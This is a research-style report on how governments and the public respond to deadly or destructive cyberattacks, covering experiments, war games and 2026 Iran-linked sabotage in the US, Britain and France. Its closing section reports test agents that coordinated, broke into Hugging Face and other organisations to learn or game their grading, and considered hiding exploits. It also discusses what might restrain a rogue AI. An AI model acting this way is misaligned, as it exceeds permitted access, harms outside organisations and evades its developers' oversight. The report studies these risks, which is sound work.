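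This explanation would weaken if an attack were large enough to produce a visible rise in deaths. If ransomware struck every hospital in a country with 10,000 inpatients, the American estimate would imply about 130 extra deaths. The true figure could be higher, because no unaffected hospitals nearby could take the overflow. Ireland came closest to this in May 2021, when ransomware disrupted hospitals across its public health service and scores of patients had to wait for treatment for cancer and other serious conditions. According to Claims Journal, Irish health executives said afterwards that they had no figures for the harm to patients. The Irish government therefore had no death toll to respond to, even if patients died because of the attack.

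## What surveys and war games show about retaliation for deadly cyberattacks

No government is known to have faced a hack by another state that directly killed its citizens, so researchers have asked people how they would respond to hypothetical ones. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to read or watch slightly different versions of the same story. If hackers derail a train in one version and ordinary terrorists derail it in another, a large difference between the groups' answers probably comes from that detail.

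To tell whether people react to the harm an attack does or to the method used, a study needs four scenarios, in which either a cyberattack or a conventional attack does or doesn't kill people. Answers should depend only on the deaths if the harm view is right, and also on the weapon if the method view is right. Most studies have used only some of these scenarios, which is one reason their results seem to conflict.

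### Equal damage from different weapons

Much of the talk of a firebreak draws on Kreps and Schneider's experiment, which asked Americans about an attack on a power plant in the United States. Different versions described a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack, according to Fischerkeller's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises* (2021). Respondents were less willing to support force after the cyberattack than after the others, even when they judged the attacks about equally large.

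This is good evidence for the method view, because people's answers depended on the weapon rather than the perceived damage. But Fischerkeller draws a different lesson from the experiment. When respondents could escalate only with the same kind of weapon the attackers had used, they were far more reluctant to do so by hacking. They may have been more forgiving of a hack, or they may have thought that hacking back was strange and risky to order. Forgiveness would protect a state that had killed people by hacking, but if the victim was only wary of cyber weapons and also had bombers, it could retaliate with those instead.

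The experiment shows that the type of weapon can affect responses to an attack. To measure the effect of deaths, researchers also have to compare lethal and nonlethal attacks.

### A derailed train on the news

In October 2018, Shandler, Gross and colleagues surveyed 1,848 adults in the United States, Britain and Israel for *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2021). Four groups each watched a different version of a realistic television report about an attack on a railway in their own country, and a fifth group saw no report. The attack was either a cyberattack or conventional terrorism, and it was either deadly or financial. In the deadly versions, it derailed a train, killed seven passengers and critically injured ten. In the financial versions, the attackers stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. In the cyber versions, nobody had yet identified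 the attacker.

Participants then rated their support for cyber strikes and missile strikes on a scale from 1 to 6. Support was as high after the deadly cyberattack as after the deadly conventional attack, but about 0.4 points lower after the cyber theft. The researchers call this a lethality threshold, meaning that people treat a hack more leniently only if nobody dies.

The cyber theft made a real but modest difference of 0.4 points, about as much as one or two steps to the right on a seven-point political scale. Each step raised support by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

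This is the best experimental support for the harm view, but it has some weaknesses. The deadly attack wrecked a train and the nonlethal one emptied bank accounts, so people may have been reacting to physical violence in general rather than to the deaths. A derailment that injured nobody would have been a better comparison. The attackers were also terrorists, and people may think differently about a foreign army. Finally, the result came mainly from Britain and Israel. American participants' support for retaliation did not vary clearly between versions, which is a problem because Kreps and Schneider found their firebreak among Americans.

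The group that saw no report supported retaliation as strongly as people who had watched the report of a deadly attack, while people told that hackers had only stolen money supported it less. In a follow-up survey of 737 people, the researchers found that participants who saw no report had imagined an attack with many casualties. Pollsters who ask about "a cyberattack" without describing it may therefore get answers about a catastrophe that respondents have imagined.

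Anger explained part of the demand for retaliation, but anxiety did not play the same role. Shandler and colleagues also cite research showing that angry people support harsh action against groups that merely resemble the attacker. The researchers didn't test whom their own participants wanted to hit, but people who had just heard that the culprit was unknown still supported strikes on "the attacker" after a deadly hack. An angry public might not insist on strong evidence before accepting a claim about who was responsible.

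### Twelve casualties in Somalia

A newer experiment kept the casualties the same but varied the method and the attacker. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets read that an attack on American forces in Somalia had caused 12 casualties, four of them US soldiers and eight Somali civilians. It was either a cyberattack or an armed attack, and the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. Each cadet chose one response from a list that included physical force, a cyber operation, sanctions, public condemnation and doing nothing.

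Only 12 percent of the cadets chose to respond to the armed attack with a cyber operation, while about a third chose to respond to the cyberattack with physical force. Sukin and Hedgecock published those two figures. The other two in this table are estimates based on their regression results.

| Type of attack, with the same casualties | Cadets choosing a cyber operation | Cadets choosing physical force |
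|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | about 44% | about 33% |
| Armed attack | 12% | about 60% |

The cadets were therefore much less likely to choose physical force when the attackers had used a computer, even though the attack had hurt the same number of people. That supports the method view, but the firebreak was far from complete, because one cadet in three still chose physical force after the cyberattack.

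The identity of the attacker mattered even more for the harshest response, a physical attack on a state. 27 percent of cadets wanted to strike Iran physically when the attacker was the Iranian army, but only 7 percent did when it was a group sponsored by Iran, although 71 percent of the cadets given this second scenario thought the group's ties to Iran were strong. By comparison, a cyberattack lowered support for a physical response by about 8 percentage points relative to an armed attack.

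The study's headline result seems to contradict this. By its count, 40.7 percent of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and only 5.0 percent after an armed attack. The difference comes partly from how Sukin and Hedgecock defined escalation. They counted physical force in response to a cyberattack as escalation, but counted physical force in response to an armed attack only if the cadet also moved from striking a proxy to striking its sponsor. A cadet responding to an armed attack by the Iranian army therefore could not be counted as escalating.

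They acknowledge the problem and compare the answers with what random choices would have produced. After a cyberattack by the Iran-sponsored group, 54 percent of choices were escalatory, compared with 43 percent if the choices had been random. After an armed attack by the same group, 9 percent were escalatory, compared with 29 percent for random choices. So chance does not explain the whole pattern. They interpret the results to mean that deniable attacks, such as hacks and attacks by proxies, make escalation more likely but keep it milder. A hack is low on the scale of possible actions, so a state can escalate a step without getting close to full-scale war.

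That is reasonable for a hack that does little damage, but less convincing for one with twelve casualties, because calling a bomb an escalation from such a hack assumes that the weapon matters more than the harm. A government that judged attacks by their harm would call the same bomb proportionate. The cadets often cited proportion to explain their choices, and many seem to have meant a response of the same kind as the attack. One wrote that a physical attack "might escalate the conflict too much".

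It is also unclear how many cadets thought anyone had died, because soldiers use "casualties" for the wounded as well as the dead. Some clearly did, since many of the written explanations mentioned killing or death. The scenario was also a little strange, because it had the attackers cross the Somali border to carry out a cyberattack and never explained how the hack had hurt people.

### Hitting back with a hack

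The railway and West Point experiments measured different things, although their results seem to conflict on whether the method of attack matters once people have been hurt. The West Point cadets had to choose one response. Shandler and colleagues instead combined support for cyber strikes and missile strikes into one score, so two people with the same score could want quite different responses.

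If the cadets' cyber and physical responses are also combined, the two studies mostly agree. The cadets were about 6 percentage points more likely to choose some kind of military response after a cyberattack than after an armed attack, a difference that could be due to chance, though their preferred weapon changed with the type of attack. Together, the studies are best read as showing that people want to retaliate about as much after a deadly hack as after a deadly bombing, but that after a hack more of them are content to retaliate by hacking. Both views of restraint would then be partly right, because deaths would create the demand for retaliation and the method of attack would affect what people accepted as retaliation.

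This reading is tentative because it combines results from civilians in three countries with results from American cadets. But Shandler has since made a compatible argument. According to Sukin and Hedgecock, he thinks that the public cannot easily tell cyber operations from other kinds, and that leaders can therefore satisfy demands for retaliation with a hack and avoid a conventional fight.

That option depends on having a hack ready, which governments often don't, as Borghard and Lonergan pointed out. A simulation by Valeriano and Jensen suggests that people may turn to harsher measures without one. They gave 400 people, mostly students and military officers, a briefing about a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. Only half could include cyber operations in their response. The researchers scored each response by how escalatory it was. About 30 percent of the people with cyber options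 chose an above-average level of escalation, compared with about 45 percent of those without.

Fischerkeller raises serious objections to the conclusion that cyber options calm a crisis. The researchers themselves classified the options as calming or escalatory. Nobody played the other side, so the simulation cannot show whether an enemy would have seen a hack as a peaceful gesture. He also says participants stated their general preference before they saw the options. The groups with cyber options already favored de-escalation more at that stage, 49 percent to 36 percent, so some of the later gap may reflect differences between the groups. The simulation varied whether participants suspected the rival of hacking, but not whether a hack had killed anyone.

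### The 52 percent who chose to de-escalate

People often cite another survey as evidence that cyber conflict stays restrained. Benjamin Jensen and David Banks described it in the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2018). They asked 800 people, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, how to respond to a crisis between the United States and China in the South China Sea. About 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent preferred offensive cyber operations.

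The published account of the survey mentions no deaths, and the question was how to handle a territorial dispute. The survey suggests that people do not rush to use cyber weapons in a crisis, but it provides almost no evidence about what they would do after hackers had killed someone. If a collision at sea had just killed fifty sailors, the 52 percent might have been much lower, whatever people thought about hacking.

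Jensen and Banks based the survey on war games that they had run with more than 100 military officers and students. In a war game, players act as a government and make a series of decisions, and referees or other players respond. The players in Jensen and Banks's games also tended to de-escalate and rarely used offensive cyber operations. Those playing China often preferred to gather intelligence and wait.

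In a separate survey about conflict within a state, respondents playing the role of an authoritarian government escalated to cyber measures 35 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those playing a democracy. They were guessing how such governments behave, so the result reflects their expectations more than the behavior of real autocrats. Still, it suggests that findings about democracies may not apply to every state that a deadly cyberattack could hit.

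### Officials who feared their own cyber weapons

Schneider reviewed six strategic games held at the U.S. Naval War College between 2011 and 2016. Between 150 and 200 government experts and senior leaders took part, and they could use every instrument of national power in each game. According to Fischerkeller, the players in five of the six games launched cyberattacks only after they had used conventional weapons. Some players feared that a cyberattack could lead to nuclear war.

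This complicates the idea that hacking is a milder option. The players treated cyber weapons as different, which fits the method view, but they thought using them first was more dangerous than other choices. In a crisis as serious as those in the games, a leader might hesitate to answer a deadly hack with another hack and use a familiar weapon instead. However, the games are old for this subject, and officials have gained far more experience with cyber operations since. Schneider told The Record that in the early 2010s people had worried that hacking would set off conflicts, but that her war games made her realise that "people react in very unusual ways to cyber operations".

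Some later games had different aims. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a game with 580 players to study how new technology affects nuclear crises. Booth and Reddie's game tested whether threats would deter a cyberattack.

The war games closest to the question came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, put American policymakers in a simulated crisis over a deadly cyberattack on the United States and concluded that the policymakers had "no coherent framework" for thinking about cyber conflict. If that is right, it would be unwise to expect either a firm firebreak or an automatic military response once people have died. Officials would work out their rules during the crisis, which fits the situation view.

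### Doubt about who did it

Hackers are harder to identify than bombers, so apparent leniency towards cyberattacks could be reluctance to punish the wrong party. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, tried to separate leniency from this reluctance. In a survey experiment with members of the public, they varied the type of attack, the scale of its effects, how certain the government was about the culprit, and how long it took to find out.

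Covertness, meaning late or uncertain attribution, had the largest effect on support for retaliation, lowering it after both physical attacks and hacks. Support was high whether the attack's effects were large or small, with no detectable difference between the two.

The finding about scale conflicts with the railway experiment. One possible explanation is that people who already strongly support retaliation after a small attack have little room to support it more after a large one. Another is that the first deaths increase support but further damage adds little.

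The finding about covertness is more important for a deadly attack. If doubt causes much of the leniency, a government that quickly and confidently blames another state would remove much of that leniency. Consistent with this, Shandler and colleagues cite a study by Jardine and Porter in which ambiguity about the attacker greatly reduced support for retaliation. They also cite work by Kreps and Das suggesting that agreement between the political parties about who was responsible can restore some of that support. These studies measure how confident people feel about who was responsible, and that confidence may be mistaken.

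Of the 245 cadets who read about insurgents with no named sponsor, 58 percent guessed that a state was behind the attack, most often Iran, followed by China and Russia. The study may have encouraged these guesses, because its story said the group had crossed a border and its survey asked about sponsors. But only 8 percent of the 245 wanted to retaliate against the suspected state, while 72 percent preferred to hit the insurgents.

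A victim might be less willing to spare the suspected sponsor if there were no insurgents to bomb instead. Sukin and Hedgecock cite a study by Leal and Musgrave, who found that Americans were more likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack by a state or a terrorist organisation than for one by unaffiliated individuals. A government could therefore raise public support for retaliation by describing an attack as the work of a state, whether or not the description was correct.

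### Deaths in an allied country

A deadly cyberattack could also draw in the victim's allies. In December 2022, researchers asked 1,424 Americans about a destructive cyberattack on an ally, either by Russia on Britain or by China on Japan. Half learned that more than a hundred of the ally's citizens had died, and half read a reminder that the United States had promised to defend the ally.

The deaths made no clear difference. On a scale from 1 to 6, average support was 3.37 for cyber retaliation and 3.26 for conventional retaliation, both slightly below the midpoint. The treaty reminder and the Russian scenario raised support for cyber retaliation, but neither clearly raised support for conventional force. The study included only cyberattacks, so it does not show whether people would have responded differently if missiles had killed a hundred people.

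This result is hard to reconcile with a simple harm view, since the attack killed many more people than the imaginary train crash did. Americans may care less about foreign deaths, but that can't fully explain the result, because an earlier experiment by Guenther and Musgrave found that deaths made Americans more willing to help a NATO ally after a Russian cyberattack.

The wording may have mattered as well. The 2022 survey included a warning that the enemy might strike back at the United States in the same way. Many surveys leave out that risk, and deaths may raise support for retaliation less when people have to consider it.

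Among people who knew more about cybersecurity, deaths tended to reduce support for cyber retaliation. They may have been more aware of the risks, or they may not have believed a story in which hackers killed a hundred people. If they didn't believe the story, a real attack would remove that disbelief.

### From respondents to presidents

All these studies use hypothetical attacks. Participants answer within minutes, alone or in a small group, and nobody dies if they are wrong. A real leader would have advisers and intelligence reports, and would face days of public grief. Some of this would encourage caution, but the fear of looking weak would encourage retaliation, and a survey can hardly reproduce that fear.

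Most of the participants were also not the people who would decide whether to retaliate. Public opinion can only influence that decision. Cadets know more about military matters than the public and tend to be more hawkish. They will soon be junior officers, who may help choose targets in the field but will not decide whether to bomb another country. The cadets' views on Iran may also be out of date, because Sukin and Hedgecock were presenting the study at conferences in 2023, before the 2026 war with Iran.

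Most of the scenarios named the culprit or gave respondents someone to blame. The railway experiment left the attacker unidentified, but respondents rated only how strongly they supported striking "the attacker". Hedgecock and Sukin varied how certain the government was, but their results do not show how people would respond to a confident accusation that later turned out to be false.

The death tolls were also small or moderate. The train crash killed seven people, the attack in Somalia killed or injured twelve, and the attack on the ally killed more than a hundred. All were far below the thousands of deaths that Mike Rogers mentioned when he explained why the United States had not done more. The firebreak seen among the cadets might not hold if an attack killed three thousand people.

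War games let players argue with one another and live with the results of earlier moves, but they also have weaknesses. Kollars and Schechter (2021), in *Pathologies of obfuscation*, argue that the cyber field changes quickly and that knowledge about cyber weapons is split among separate groups, which makes it hard to write realistic scenarios or produce usable data. Curry, in *Playing the Future*, describes replaying past operations to make up for the shortage of real cyber campaigns to study. Replays can help researchers understand how attackers think, but they cannot realistically model a government's response to mass deaths, because none of the operations available to replay is known to have directly killed anyone.

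## How governments answered the sabotage blamed on Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and the war had not ended by December. Between July and November, hackers suspected of working for Iran interfered with water systems in the United States, a power plant in Britain, and refrigeration in France and other European countries. These governments faced real damage, unlike the people in survey experiments.

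However, the response to these attacks may not show how governments would act in peacetime, because the United States was at war with the main suspect and Europe's relations with Iran were already poor. In February, days before the strikes began, the European Union had listed Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps as a terrorist organisation over the repression of protests, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea prepara nuevas sanciones contra Irán por los ciberataques* (2026).

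### Water systems in Minnesota and other states

On 26 and 27 July, hackers attacked equipment that Minnesota towns use to monitor and control their water systems remotely. State officials counted more than 30 affected systems. On 30 July the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency said utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. Michigan soon reported attacks on nine systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Water supply cyberattacks spread as Michigan follows Minnesota in reporting hacks* (2026). The Telegraph, a British newspaper, later put the total at 12 states, according to the Israeli news site Ynet.

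The attackers changed passwords and other settings on the devices that run equipment such as pumps, so operators could no longer see or control some of it. Some utilities lost water pressure and others had flooding, according to Mint's *US water systems targeted in cyberattacks across seven states, FBI warns*. The FBI warned that a loss of pressure could let untreated groundwater seep into drinking water pipes. Some authorities told residents to boil their water.

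Most of the known disruption was brief. In Braham, a small city north of Minneapolis, workers found on a Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. The mayor, Nate George, said they isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes, while residents drew on the city's water tower (SAN's *Officials suspect Iran is behind cyberattacks on Minnesota's water*). Another town, Maple Plain, declared a local emergency and ended it by Wednesday. Minnesota's count of more than 30 systems includes every one where investigators confirmed malicious activity, even if the water never stopped, the state's IT agency told Fortune (2026), so it is a much better measure of how widely the hackers got in than of how much harm they did.

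The hackers may not have wanted to do much more. Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said the point of such attacks was their psychological effect (Mojtahedi, 2026, *Iran used water hacks to intimidate not cripple, experts say*). But the attackers could hardly have known what would happen in every town once operators lost control of their pumps.

### An American dispute over who did it

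American investigators suspected Iran almost at once. On 22 July, days before the Minnesota attacks, seven US agencies had linked similar attacks on water equipment to hackers affiliated with Iran. *Trump says Iran not to blame for Minnesota cyberattack* (Vicens, 2026) reports that a state intelligence-sharing centre in Minnesota found the new attacks "aligned" with an allegedly Iranian campaign. The attackers also demanded no ransom, which made ordinary criminals less likely culprits.

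These clues fit Iran but do not prove much. Anyone who wanted to frame Iran could have learned from official warnings what kind of equipment its hackers were attacking. The lack of a ransom demand makes a criminal gang less likely, but not another state or anyone else who wasn't seeking money.

Officials told the New York Times that someone might have posed as Iranian hackers to increase tension between the two countries, although experts thought this unlikely, according to FOX 9's *Iran possibly linked to MN water system cyberattacks*. Mint, citing CBS, reports that officials were investigating this possibility. Neither account describes any evidence of an imitation, so officials may have considered it only as a sensible precaution.

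President Trump rejected suspicions of Iran at a Camp David cabinet meeting on 31 July. "I think I blame it on Minnesota because they're grossly incompetent," he said, and criticised the state's Democratic governor, Tim Walz. Trump did not say who he thought had carried out the attacks, and the White House declined to elaborate. Walz replied that Trump "knows exactly who is responsible".

Federal officials then said privately that Iran was still the main suspect, though they had no conclusive evidence, according to Ynet's *Iran suspected in cyberattack on US water systems*. George, a Republican, said the authorities were "pretty confident" Iranians were responsible but were reluctant to say so publicly.

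Trump may simply have doubted the evidence, which was incomplete. But he also had reasons not to blame Iran. Walz was a political opponent, and blaming Iran would have led reporters to ask how Trump would respond. Alex Orleans, an analyst at the firm Sublime Security, thought the hackers wanted to turn Americans against the war (The Jerusalem Post's *Minnesota sees over 30 municipal water systems hacked, officials suspect Iran*). If so, Trump would have helped them by admitting that Iran had reached the water supply of small American towns.

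Whatever his motive, Trump was able to avoid responding because the culprit was uncertain, which is how supporters of the method view expect deniability to work. This offers little reassurance, though, because a president who wanted to strike Iran could have cited the same preliminary findings as a reason to do so. Trump would also have found it much harder to keep blaming the governor if the attack had killed people.

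By 9 November, more than three months after the water attacks, the United States had not formally blamed anyone for them, according to MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026). It was even more guarded about shops on American military bases, where food spoiled over the summer after refrigerators and freezers heated up overnight. Some officials suspected Iran, but the Pentagon had not said whether a cyberattack was the cause.

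### Four days without a small British power plant

Also in July, a cyberattack shut down a British power plant for four days. The public learned of it only on 22 August, when the Telegraph reported that the hackers were linked to Iran. The newspaper believed this was the first hack to stop a power plant in Britain.

The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed that an incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator" but did not name it (Zorz, 2026, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*). The outage had no noticeable effect on the electricity supply. A government source told the Telegraph that the plant was "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". Neither Shanks nor a government spokesman accused Iran in their quoted statements. The government briefed the heads of energy companies and gave firms security advice.

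Secrecy made this restraint easy, because people could not demand retaliation for an attack they had not heard about. The same source said the plant was far too small to be legally required to report cyber incidents. Similar attacks on small plants may therefore never become public, and the evidence for restraint may omit some cases in which governments did nothing. Deaths would be much harder to keep out of the news, although officials might be able to pass them off as accidental for a while.

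### Overheated freezers in France

The French attack did much more visible damage. On the night of 11 October, hackers took control of refrigeration at about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets and, by some accounts, at some smaller shops. They changed the defrosting settings so that the equipment heated instead of cooled. Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges*. The Paris prosecutor said the attackers had also disabled the alarms that should have warned of the heat.

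Shops threw away tonnes of food, and the overheated units started at least 15 fires. The Intermarché chain alone reported losses of "tens of millions of euros" in a day. The hackers also attacked several small hydroelectric plants, where France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, found "moderate effects".

Three weeks later, on the night of 1 November, hackers changed the settings of cold stores used by the French national blood service. The stores held frozen plasma for transfusions and blood samples used to monitor them. According to *Cyberattacks sabotage French blood banks after supermarkets hit* (James, 2026), the hackers reset units that normally ran at about -30°C to 110°C. A technician noticed the temperature rising that night. Staff moved some of the blood to other cold stores, and the service said it had lost none of its stock.

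On 2 November, shops in other European countries found that their fridges and freezers had warmed up too. The attack affected about 40 Delhaize shops in Belgium and Luxembourg. Accounts differ on how many countries were involved, but several include Belgium, Luxembourg, Sweden, Ireland and Estonia. More than 100 establishments were affected, according to ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026).

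Neither the officials nor the reporters who described these attacks in France, Britain and the United States mentioned any deaths.

### France names the Revolutionary Guards

On 9 November, four weeks after the supermarket attack, France formally blamed the Revolutionary Guards. ANSSI identified the attackers as Shahid Kaveh, a Guards hacking unit that has used the name CyberAv3ngers. The American government had linked that name to attacks on water facilities in 2023 and 2024.

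ANSSI cited the hackers' infrastructure, a connection to a propaganda outlet and traces of Farsi. The Paris prosecutor added that some internet addresses led back to Iran. These clues are weak by themselves, because an imitator could fake the language and perhaps the addresses. A better clue came from Cyber Isnaad Front, which ANSSI considers a front for the Guards. In early October, shortly before the supermarket attack, the group released a video about its sabotage of an Israeli food plant that included a taunt in French. The taunt suggests that the group had France in mind, but it wasn't a claim of responsibility for the supermarket attack.

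France may have had stronger evidence that it did not publish. Its intelligence services contributed to the findings, and Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot promised to show evidence to his European colleagues.

Iran's foreign ministry called the accusations "baseless and biased" on 10 November and mocked a government that couldn't control the temperature of its refrigerators. According to *تحرك فرنسي لفرض عقوبات جديدة على إيران*, an article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, the ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, later said that an Israel-based security company had warned of weaknesses in the French systems five or six months before the attack. If that is true, other attackers could have known about the weaknesses, but it doesn't clear Iran, which could have read the same warning.

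As of mid-November, France had been careful to blame Iran's Revolutionary Guards only for the October attack on French territory, and no government had publicly blamed anyone for the attacks on the blood service or on shops elsewhere in Europe. The methods looked similar, but a second group could have copied the October attack after three weeks of news coverage.

Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, was less careful. When she announced on 16 November that the EU was preparing sanctions, she cited "recent cyberattacks" in France as proof of Iran's reach. Listeners could easily have taken that to include the blood banks. Blame for one well-studied attack can spread in this way to others that investigators have not yet explained, especially when the public already believes it knows the culprit.

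### Warrants, sanctions and what France kept secret

France summoned the Iranian ambassador to protest and opened a judicial investigation into cybercrime on behalf of a foreign power. The prosecutor sought the arrest of the head of the Guards' cyber branch and two commanders of Shahid Kaveh. ABC News reports that her office had issued international warrants, while MTPR says it was only requesting them.

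Barrot also asked the EU for sanctions, which need the agreement of all 27 member states. He expected approval on 14 December, according to Townhall's *Iran Sanctions* (2026), an opinion column that criticises Europe for announcing sanctions more readily than it enforces them. The column puts trade in goods between the EU and Iran at €3.7 billion in 2025. Some of that was food and medicine, but Europe still seems to have had tougher economic measures available.

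Sanctions on individual hackers can fail to prevent further attacks. The United States had sanctioned two of the three men in 2024, according to Head Topics' *France blames Iran's Revolutionary Guards for supermarket fridge cyberattacks, vows EU sanctions*. If the French accusation is right, they still attacked 700 supermarkets two years later.

France's public diplomatic response was milder than Albania's expulsion of Iranian diplomats in 2022. This is a little surprising, because the attack on France started fires, while the one on Albania mostly disrupted computers. France may have wanted to keep talking to Tehran during a war, or it may have planned to do something else in secret.

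Barrot said that France ruled out "nothing" and that its response could include measures "we may not disclose publicly", according to JNS's *France to summon Iranian envoy, seek EU sanctions over cyberattack* (2026). He may have meant hacking back, or only wanted Iran to worry about it. No French counterattack has come to light, but a successful covert operation might look like an ordinary breakdown in Iran, so the public record can show only that France did not retaliate openly.

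### American retaliation during a war

The American response to the water attacks was mostly defensive. The FBI investigated, and federal agencies told utilities to disconnect vulnerable equipment from the internet. By 20 August, support was growing for stricter oversight of utilities and more money to help them, according to *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026).

American officials had earlier sounded more willing to respond, and the FBI's Brett Leatherman had called destructive attacks a red line. After hackers flooded parts of some water facilities, the FBI's notice mentioned only "malicious cyber actors". The FBI may not have considered brief flooding destructive. But because the notice named no culprit, officials never had to say whether Iran had crossed the line.

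The war could hide a response, as in Ukraine after 2022, since American commanders might have chosen a target partly because of the water attacks. On 23 November the Treasury imposed new sanctions on 30 exchange houses, front companies and facilitators, but it accused them of helping Iran evade earlier sanctions. By 1 December the Trump administration was reportedly considering strikes on Iran's leaders. *Sanctions Update* (2026), from the American law firm Steptoe, links those plans to Iranian strikes on Gulf countries and shipping and to a wish to remove hardliners, but not to hacking.

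### Why these cases don't settle the effect of deaths

France is the most useful of the three cases. The supermarket attack succeeded, unlike the attack on Poland's energy system in December 2025. France was confident enough to name a state publicly, and it was not fighting that state. "France is not even involved in this, really," the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said of the war. France still turned to prosecutors and sanctions. This is good evidence that a government can show restraint in its public response after a hack causes fires and large losses at home.

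The harm view can easily explain this, because supermarkets can replace food, and even NotPetya's far larger losses had not led any government to use force. The method view can explain it too, but the case does not particularly support that view, because France would probably not have bombed Iran even if Iranian agents had sneaked into the shops and raised the freezer temperatures by hand.

The situation view fits these cases slightly less well, because the United States, which was fighting Iran, said and did less in public about the attacks on its water systems than France did about those on its supermarkets. This is only weak evidence against the view, since the attacks in the United States seem to have done less lasting damage, the evidence against Iran was less complete, and the war could have hidden any retaliation. France also had no equivalent of Trump's quarrel with Walz.

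None of the cases involved direct deaths, which might have changed the response more than anything else. The hackers attacked the supermarkets at night, when few people would have been inside, but many French shops have flats above them. If one of the 15 fires had spread upstairs and killed a family, the French government would have faced four weeks of questions about the dead before it was ready to name the attacker. We can't tell from its response to spoiled food whether it would have accused Iran sooner, with weaker evidence, or chosen the same warrants and sanctions.

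If the technician at the blood service had noticed the heat too late, hospitals might have run short of plasma, and a patient might have died because a transfusion was delayed. While doctors argued about the cause of death, most people would have assumed that Iran was responsible, although by mid-November France had still not publicly accused anyone of the attack.

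## Whether a rogue AI would cause deaths that states have avoided

Governments have several reasons not to kill people by hacking. They fear retaliation, they want to keep their secret access to foreign networks, and a deadly attack could break the law and cost them allies. Attacks on machinery are also hard. A rogue AI would share some of these reasons and not others, depending mostly on what it was trying to do. (An AI "wants" something, in the sense used here, if its actions consistently push towards it, whether or not it feels anything.)

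Some evidence on this comes from the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into real organisations without anyone telling them to. An agent is an AI model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It gave tens of thousands of agents separate tasks, each of which required exploiting a particular flaw. Perhaps a third of the tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited in the way the task required. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability.

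About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

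The agents mainly wanted to know how OpenAI would score their test. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed a grader would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and 97 showed interest in the scoring. The agents attacked a company because of this mistaken belief about the grader. OpenAI was not using a grader of that kind, and they could have passed by handing in their answers.

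Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026).

Other developers and testers soon reported similar behaviour. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, then found that its test agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*, an agent tried to insert malicious code into open-source software. None of these incidents is known to have caused deaths or physical damage.

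The Hugging Face agents only partly fit the definition of a rogue AI. Nobody had authorised the attack, and OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, a week after it ended. But a fully rogue AI would run somewhere its developer could not reach, whereas these agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and the company could have switched them off if it had understood what they were doing.

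AI systems also carry out attacks that people direct. One example is the July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government, which reportedly reached energy companies as well. The people behind such an attack can still fear retaliation, even if software carries out most of it, so the usual reasons for restraint apply to them unless they lose control of the software.

### Reasons for restraint that an AI might share

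The best argument for expecting restraint from a rogue AI is that killing people could expose it. A government that kills people by hacking puts its cities and economy at risk. A rogue AI has neither, but it needs computers to run on and time to finish its work. A blackout that killed a hundred people would lead investigators to search every network involved, so an AI that needed to stay hidden would have a good reason not to cause one.

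The argument fails if the AI expects someone else to be blamed. If Iran were blamed, air strikes there would not hurt an AI running on rented computers in Brazil, and a war might leave the governments fighting it with less time to look for the AI.

Threats are also less effective if the AI runs as many copies, since the rest carry on when one is shut down. In July some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn about the scoring. One volunteer was allowed to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Many of the volunteers believed they had already failed or had little time left, so they had little to lose. By contrast, an agent that still expected to pass removed its own risky experiment minutes before handing in its work. The agents seem to have weighed what they stood to lose. If other AI systems behave similarly, threats might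 deter one that still hopes to succeed but have little effect on one that sees no way to succeed.

An AI with long-term plans would have the same reason as government hackers to save its access to a network for later. At least one of the July agents considered keeping a method to itself for a while, partly because wider use might lead someone to fix the flaw. But most agents shared their discoveries freely. They had little reason to save their access, because they had a task to finish within days and no obvious use for the access afterwards.

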